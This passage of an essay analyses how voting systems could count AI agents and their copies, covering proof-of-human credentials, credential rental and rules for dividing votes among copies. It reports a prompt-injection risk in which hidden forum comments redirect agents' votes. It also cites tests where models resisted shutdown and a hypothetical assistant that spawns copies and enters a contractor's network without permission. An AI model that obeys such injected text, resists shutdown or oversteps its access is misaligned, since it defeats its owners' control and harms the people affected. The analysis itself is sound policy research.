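AgentLair gives each such human three free emails, then charges one cent per email. If a person registers ten agents, the website can see that all ten lead to the same number, so they share the three free emails. Unchained reported that in June 2026 World extended AgentKit to widely used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A World engineer said in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that later versions would also accept other credentials, such as passports. Unless World can match a passport to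 an iris scan, some people could then have two root credentials.

In an election, the agent with 60 copies would get one vote in total, and none if its owner had already voted. Three agents that work for one person and disagree with one another would have to share that person's vote. A thousand people who all use the same assistant would have a thousand votes between them, even if the assistant gave every one of them the same advice. An agent without a human owner would have none. The system counts humans, and agents only deliver their votes. (Whether an agent should ever have a vote in its own right is a separate question.)

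Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes the same ratio for whole countries, with one AI delegate per citizen voting on every law. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their delegate and could take over on matters they cared about. Lavi calls the plan speculative, partly because the people with enough power to set it up would have to give that power up.

AgentBook would need changes before a DAO could use it for private voting. A lookup that always returns the same number for a wallet would let anyone collect a person's whole voting record under that number, even without knowing the person's name. This would defeat World ID's protection against linking one ballot to the next.

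### Can someone rent the credential?

A limit of one root credential per human still works when the participants are AI agents. An operator who wants 500 votes needs 500 people, and running 500 copies of an agent isn't enough.

But each person has to do very little. They register a wallet address supplied by the operator as their agent's, and the operator's software can vote from it until the registration ends or the person cancels it. At Idena, puppets had to keep coming back to solve puzzles. At the Indonesian wage used earlier, half an hour's work by 500 people costs about $180. Registering a wallet requires that payment only once, whereas attending every two weeks would cost about $4,700 a year. People might well ask for more, but even at the $30 that Buterin thought would persuade most people to scan their eyes for someone else, 500 lasting votes would cost $15,000, which is cheap if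 the DAO controls $10 million.

Nobody seems to have documented a trade in rented agent credentials, but the system is new, and people had already sold ordinary World IDs by 2023.

Technical checks on the agent don't help much. *AI Identity* suggests tying a credential to one sealed section of one computer's chip, which would make it harder to run hundreds of agents on a single credential, but an operator with 500 rented credentials and 500 sealed programs would still pass. Detecting the operator by the agents' behavior would also be difficult, because 500 rented agents that vote alike resemble 500 customers of one popular assistant.

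*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that people should be able to restrict what an agent may do on their behalf, so that someone could let an agent shop but not vote. This protects owners who would otherwise give away their vote by accident, but a person who is renting out their vote will give the agent permission to use it.

A DAO could also use changeable ballots, so that a ballot someone casts in person replaces the one their agent cast. But a person who registers a wallet for a few dollars may not come back to check how the agent voted.

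An attacker may not need to pay the owners. *AI Identity* points out that an agent's credentials stay valid after an attacker has taken over its instructions. Event Horizon's agents read the forum before they vote, so anyone who can post there could try to hide instructions in a comment. If hundreds of members use the same software, one successful comment could redirect hundreds of properly verified votes. Lavi also considers direct manipulation of the delegates a serious problem that is hard to prevent.

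The most direct protection is to ask the human again. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to confirm that a real person approved a particular action by an AI. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that combine proof-of-human credentials with a check that the person is live. If a DAO required this before every vote, an operator would have to gather all 500 people each time, as at Idena, and a hijacked agent couldn't vote without its owner's approval. However, members would once again have to take part in every vote, and Event Horizon had brought in agents because members wouldn't do that.

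## Is a copied mind a fake voter or a new one, and how should its votes be counted?

Tracing every agent to a verified human works as long as agents only deliver people's votes. If a community admitted AI agents as members, it would have to decide whether an agent and its copies were one member or many. Iris scans, vouching and timed puzzles were not built to answer that question, since their designers assumed that a community has a definite number of members.

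### A thousand agents, three ways

If 1,000 agents that run on the same AI model all apply for votes, their histories could differ in ways that matter for the count.

A woman named Priya may be running all 1,000 agents. If she has told each one to support her proposal, their ballots express only her decision. This is an ordinary Sybil attack, and the community should count one vote for Priya and none for the agents. It may have trouble discovering that she is behind them, but once it does, how to count the votes is clear.

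Or an AI agent may have started the other 999 instances itself to get through a large job, without any human telling it how to vote. Each instance is a running copy of the model with its own task, but they all share a memory and work toward the same goal. They vote alike, but nobody is being deceived, since each instance exists, reads the proposal and comes to a conclusion. Still, 1,000 ballots from this swarm reflect hardly more judgment than one.

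The copies may instead have separated five years ago. Since then, one has scheduled operating theatres and another has negotiated shipping contracts, so they have different memories and often disagree. Identical twins develop from one cell, and each still gets a vote.

Real copies wouldn't stay in one of these groups. Priya's agents might start pursuing goals she never gave them, and a swarm becomes a set of separate agents gradually, with no clear date for the change. Separate copies can also merge again. If a swarm separates on Monday and pools its memories on Friday, it is unclear how many voters there were on Wednesday.

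### Is there a true number to find?

Douceur's model contains a fixed set of entities, which an observer may count incorrectly. Measuring accuracy also requires a true count. Nobody can calculate World's false match rate, for example, without knowing which irises belong to different people. A true count seems knowable in principle for Priya's agents and for copies that separated years ago, but it is less clear that one exists for the swarm.

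Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that voting rules can't assume a definite number of persons. They use the philosopher John Rawls's political definition of a person as anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. They argue that neither capacity requires feelings, so even an AI system without feelings could be a person. They think no current system qualifies, but one that did could split into any number of duplicates, merge them, or restore an earlier version of itself. They see no clear answer to how many persons such a system would contain, and they leave open how many votes it should have.

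Their doubt applies most strongly to agents that constantly split and merge. Two copies that have led separate lives for five years are about as easy to count as two people. Very short-lived instances may not be hard cases either, because Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that persons exercise these capacities over a whole life. An instance that runs for a few minutes might have feelings, but they find it much less clear that it could be a person.

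Other writers disagree about which unit to count. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats every running instance as a separate subject, though it allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) requires a lasting identity, because a person who doesn't persist can't be held responsible for an act. A personality that looks the same in every instance doesn't meet this requirement. A robot might meet it more easily if its own hardware held its memory, did all of its thinking and nobody else's, and could not be backed up. The two papers differ partly because the first is about whom we might harm and the second is about who can be held responsible. A voter presumably needs both an interest in the outcome and an identity that lasts for some time.

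*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out four candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers for what the mind is: the model, the physical instance (the hardware running it), the virtual instance (the model as it runs in one conversation) and the thread (which follows a conversation even if another model takes it over). Suppose a company runs two models on 50 machines, one model per machine. The machines handle 1,000 conversations, and the second model takes over midway in half of them. The company is running two minds if each model is a mind, 50 if each physical instance is, 1,500 if each virtual instance is, and 1,000 if each thread is.

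A community could choose one of these units by convention, as states choose a voting age even though people mature at different ages. But nobody can turn 18 faster in order to vote, while an operator can rearrange its agents to fit almost any definition. It can open more conversations if each thread gets a vote, or use more machines if each machine does. The choice of unit therefore depends more on how hard each unit is to multiply than on what a mind really is.

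### Answering for what an agent does

The law faces a similar problem when an agent causes harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents, and one of the agents uses a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives three months later, most of the agents no longer exist.

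Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need to establish. "Thin" identity links each of an agent's acts to the human it acted for, much as banks must know their customers. "Thick" identity distinguishes agents from one another, so that the law can penalize the right one when no human could have prevented the harm.

Thick identity distinguishes agents by their goals, which are defined by behavior and not by feelings. Imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna never deters Betty, and the court has to treat them as two agents. If each is content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, and the court has to treat them as one.

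Copies of a model don't necessarily share goals. Two instances of the same model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, might cooperate or might compete for the same budget. There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when the prompt said that this was the only copy. This suggests the existence of other copies makes some difference to them, though the effect was small and the models may just have been responding to the dramatic wording.

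Since nobody can reliably inspect an agent's goals, Arbel and colleagues propose having agents manage property through "A-corps", registered companies that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp can hold money, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and it acts only through a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. An agent that hands full control to another with different goals will probably lose the company's money, including what it needs to pay for computing. Careless companies should go broke, so over time each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and outsiders don't need to know how many instances run it.

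Giving each A-corp one vote would give agents a new reason to split into many companies. Arbel and colleagues don't suggest doing so, and they expect humans to keep the vote as a check on the companies. They consider whether agents might set up an A-corp for every instance anyway, and think not, because each company costs money to register and fund and splitting up is inconvenient for a business. But if each company had a vote, a swarm with $1 million could form 1,000 companies with $1,000 each and have 1,000 votes. It would also have less to lose, since a court that found one company liable could at first reach only that company's $1,000. Courts can look behind a company set up to dodge debts, but someone would have to prove that this was its purpose.

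Counting by goals would also go wrong as a rule for ballots. An operator holds Rosa's key, so she has no say even though her goals differ from the operator's, while a married couple may agree about everything and still have two votes. Shared goals can help us work out whom a penalty will deter, but not who is entitled to an opinion.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes legal persons that the law creates for convenience, such as companies, from human beings, whom it recognizes as persons because of what they are. An A-corp belongs with the companies. States generally don't let companies vote in public elections, so registration wouldn't settle whether the agents behind an A-corp deserve a vote.

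### The case for no AI votes

The simplest answer is to give AI systems no vote at all. According to Alexander and colleagues, every legal system that has ruled on the question treats them as objects. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills to rule out legal personhood for AI. If AI systems can't vote, neither a swarm nor a set of long-separated copies can outvote anybody. Priya could still rent other people's credentials, but that is a problem under every rule.

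This answer could be unjust if some AI systems turned out to matter morally. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an adult human's. She lives under laws and economic rules but can't own property, vote or otherwise influence those rules. This plausibly wrongs her, because anyone with her abilities has a strong interest in having a say. The ease of copying Emma is a reason to be careful about how a community counts her vote, but it doesn't affect whether she has an interest in voting. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly argue that a community can't refuse to recognize a person on the grounds that recognition would complicate its theories.

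Few people think current systems have Emma's abilities, so giving them no vote seems the right default. It also means a community doesn't have to decide what to count before it has any experience. It is harder to say what a community should do if it comes to believe that some agents are like Emma, because they would still be easy to copy.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that if digital minds had equal political rights and multiplied quickly, they would soon be a huge majority, with control over taxes, welfare payments and property law. If humans could copy themselves, Shulman and Bostrom expect that we would amend our constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For instance, someone who created a duplicate might have to share their vote with it. They argue that if we would accept such a limit for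 ourselves, we may also impose it on digital minds.

This argument has the advantage of not treating AI systems as inferior, but its weakness is that the copies never agreed to anything. Parents don't share their votes with their children, and a copy didn't choose its origin any more than a child did. The main difference is that children take 18 years to grow up and often vote against their parents. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a later list of tentative proposals, builds on this difference. It suggests that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the production.

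### One member becomes 1,000

Nobody has yet held an election in which copied agents voted in their own right, so we can compare possible rules only by calculation and by what happened to similar rules elsewhere. For example, a community might have 900 humans and 100 AI agents, and one of the agents might copy itself until there are 1,000 instances of it, including the original. All the instances vote alike, and no other member makes copies.

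| Rule | Votes of the 1,000 instances | Votes of other members | Instances' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 1,000 | 999 | 50.03% |
| One vote per family of copies | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| One vote divided among the copies | 1 (a thousandth each) | 999 | 0.1% |
| One-year waiting period, during the year | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| One-year waiting period, after the year | 1,000 | 999 | 50.03% |
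| Licensed copying, separate chamber | see below | see below | see below |

If each copy gets one vote, a single agent can gain a majority by copying itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same objection, that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. The result is the same as when the proposer opened 60 more wallets, even though the new voters are real.

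A community might try to exclude only flimsy copies, by giving a vote to any mind that passes a test of ability or memory. The lemma that the Circle team proved about splitting tokens among wallets suggests that this wouldn't help, though extending it to minds is an inference. If the cheapest mind that passes the test costs *m* to run, an operator who can spend *a* on computing can always get floor(*a*/*m*) votes by running copies of that mind. If *m* is $20, then $100,000 buys 5,000 votes and $200,000 buys 10,000. The operator's votes grow in proportion to spending on computing, while an honest agent that spends twice as much on its own thinking still has one vote.

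A stricter test raises *m* for everyone, so it mostly excludes agents with little money, just as a harder puzzle excluded the cheap laptop in Douceur's network. Giving bigger minds more votes at a diminishing rate wouldn't help either, because the operator would build many small ones instead.

Computing power is in some ways a worse basis for votes than tokens. A buyer who ruins a DAO is left with worthless tokens, but an operator who rents computers can return them. The operator may also need only a few. If a copy takes ten minutes to read a proposal and vote, one machine can run 1,008 copies one after another during a week of voting. The community could prevent this by making every voter run at the same moment, which is the condition Douceur thought no large network could meet.

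*m* is not necessarily a cost either. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to multiply for as long as their work pays for their hardware. An operator whose copies covered their own hardware costs would get their votes at no net cost, and only demand for the copies' labor would limit their number.

### Sharing a vote among copies

Under one vote per family, the swarm gets the single vote that its judgment seems to deserve. But the copies that separated five years ago also share one vote, which is unfair to them and more so every year. The community would also have to define a family. If everything that runs on the same model is one family, millions of agents working for unrelated people would share a vote. If a family is only the descendants of one agent, somebody has to record every copy. A rule that merges related voters also works only while they disclose that they are related. Operators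 of Idena's pools could break them up to get a vote for each account, and a copy could hide its origin by changing its memory and some of its settings.

Dividing one vote among the copies, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, handles disagreement better. If 600 of 1,000 copies favor a proposal and 400 oppose it, they add 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other. Copying never increases the total, so the rule resists splitting as well as token voting does, without depending on wealth. It also discourages careless copying, because every copy reduces its creator's share.

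Dividing one vote equally among a mind and its copies would create a new kind of attack. Someone could steal an opponent's software and memory and make 999 copies, leaving the opponent with a thousandth of a vote. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the crimes that digital minds might suffer, and under this rule it would also be a way to win an election. The obvious remedy is to count only copies that the original agreed to make.

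Consent is also difficult. For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft 40 constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the characters in a debate. Rules about consent to modification appeared in 35 of the 40 drafts, and some covered splitting an agent or merging it with another. None addressed whether an agent's consent before a split still binds the agents that exist afterwards. The prompts shaped these drafts, which don't show what AI agents would want, but the question still matters. If an agent agrees that each copy will have a thousandth of a vote, and the copies later disagree, it isn't obvious that they made that promise.

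The most serious weakness of making copies share votes is that an operator doesn't need copies. Priya could build 1,000 agents from different models, with different memories, and train every one to support her cause. They would be unrelated by any test of descent. Bostrom and Shulman's warning still applies, since it is about mass-produced minds in general. To address this, the rule would have to make creators share their votes with every mind they make, not just their duplicates. It would then have to specify whether an agent's creator is the person who set it up or the company that trained the model. If it is the company, a handful of firms would be sharing their votes with most of the agents in the world.

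### Time, licences and separate chambers

A waiting period would give a new copy a vote after, say, a year on its own. This is the only one of these rules that treats the swarm and the long-separated copies differently, and it fits Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's idea that a person is somebody who lasts. States similarly require immigrants to live in the country for some years before they can become citizens and vote.

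Delays have a mixed record in DAOs. Snapshots stop flash loans but not patient buyers, such as the group that gathered Compound tokens for four months. A one-year wait may not deter someone who can copy software. If a copy costs $20 a month to run, running 1,000 copies for a year costs $240,000, which an operator might well pay for control of a $10 million treasury. Copies that earn enough to cover their running costs would cost the operator nothing. The copies also won't necessarily diverge during the wait. If they pool their memories every night, they will be as uniform after a year as on the first day. The community could ask for evidence of independence, but operators can manufacture it, as fake donors could under Gitcoin's matching formula. A delay at least gives other members time to notice 999 applications and object.

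Under licensed creation, nobody could make a voting copy without permission. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, and bonds large enough to support the new mind. A quota can be weak if copies get licences of their own. Suppose every voter, including each new copy, may make one copy a year. The agent in the example would double its votes every year and have 1,024 after ten years, against the 999 other members. If the whole family shared one licence a year, it would have 11 votes after ten years, or about 1% of the total. A bond is a price per vote, so the lemma applies again.

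One constitution in Ricaud and Galushko's experiment contains such a rule. An agent may use at most 2% of its daily computing to copy itself, and anything beyond routine maintenance needs approval from at least 70% of a group called resource stewards. By the researchers' measure, this was the only one of the 627 clauses in the 40 drafts that fell extremely far from both human constitutions and digital-rights law. As a voting safeguard, the cap again favors agents with more computing power, since an agent with 100 times as much may use 100 times as much for copies. The approval rule is stricter, but it lets any group with more than 30% of the stewards choose whose copies to block, and stewards have good reason to refuse copies they expect to vote against them.

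The last option is to have humans and AI members vote in separate chambers and require both to agree. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a related possibility when they ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or deal with each other as two peoples. However many copies the agent made, it could not pass anything against a human majority. But it has only 99 rivals in the AI chamber, so its 1,000 votes would be 91% of the total there, and it could veto anything the humans wanted. The AI chamber would still need one of the other rules for counting its own members.

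Separate chambers also require the community to know who is human, and Xia and colleagues point out that any cap on AI voting power does too. Iris scans come closest to establishing this, but an operator with rented credentials could still vote in the human chamber. A fixed split may also be unfair. If the two chambers have equal power, the AI chamber counts for as much as a million humans whether it has three members or a billion. This is hard to reconcile with a principle that Shulman and Bostrom take seriously, that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

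Of these rules, dividing one vote among copies seems the best starting point, because a member can't gain votes by copying itself and copies that disagree can still vote differently. A community could let each copy's share grow slowly the longer it lives apart, up to a full vote. That would be fairer to copies that have diverged, but an operator could again gain votes by making copies and waiting, so the community would need to limit how much a whole family's vote can grow each year. The rule would still depend on an honest record of who made whom.

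### Would a state do better than a DAO?

Most of the evidence here comes from DAOs, where anyone with a wallet can join, members who dislike a decision can sell their tokens and leave, and hardly anybody polices the votes. States have courts, registers of citizens, and power over the buildings where computers run. A critic could reasonably object that the failures of DAOs are weak evidence of how a state would cope with copied voters.

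States could keep better records of agents, though registers of humans work partly because births are slow and have witnesses, which isn't true of copying an agent. A law could make up for some of this. Arbel and colleagues propose a national register of A-corps, a duty on agents to show their credentials in any significant transaction, and a duty on businesses to check them. The technology already exists, since web browsers verify the identity of websites billions of times a day. They contrast their scheme with DAOs and think it should probably avoid blockchains, which were designed to work without governments or names. Such a register could show who owns each agent, which would be enough to deal with Priya. It would be less useful for showing which agents are related, because it records what owners declare, and an owner who wanted extra votes would declare 1,000 related agents as unrelated.

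Courts are also a strong defense against Priya, who can go to prison, but a weaker one against a swarm. Bostrom and Shulman note that legal penalties rely on individuals fearing punishment, which minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal would undermine. A court could delete one copy without deterring the other 999. They suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or its creator instead. The A-corp would at least have some money for a court to seize.

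The strongest part of the objection is control over hardware. Each copied mind, unlike an extra wallet, needs a computer to run on, and a state can license and inspect data centers, which no DAO can do. How far this goes depends on *m*. If a mind that qualifies for a vote needs a rack of expensive chips, the state only has to watch large buildings, but if it fits on a laptop, the state has to watch personal computers too. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and say that society must be able to govern any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest that an AI inspector could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. People would need to trust the inspector a great deal, along with whoever wrote the list of crimes. Even then, one state can't search another's computers, and a group of copies spread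 over several countries could survive a crackdown in any one of them.

A state has better defenses than a DAO, but it also has more to lose. Members can leave a DAO, which limits the harm a captured vote can do. Proof of Humanity's two sides, for example, could split and each keep its own rules. Citizens can't easily leave a state, which also controls taxes, property and the police. Whoever won its elections with copies would gain far more than a $10 million treasury, and could afford to spend far more on winning.

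A state would also find it harder to correct a mistake. Idena could change the rules that favored its pools because members outside them still had most of the votes. If a state gave every copy a vote and later decided this was unwise, it would have to ask the copies to vote for the change.
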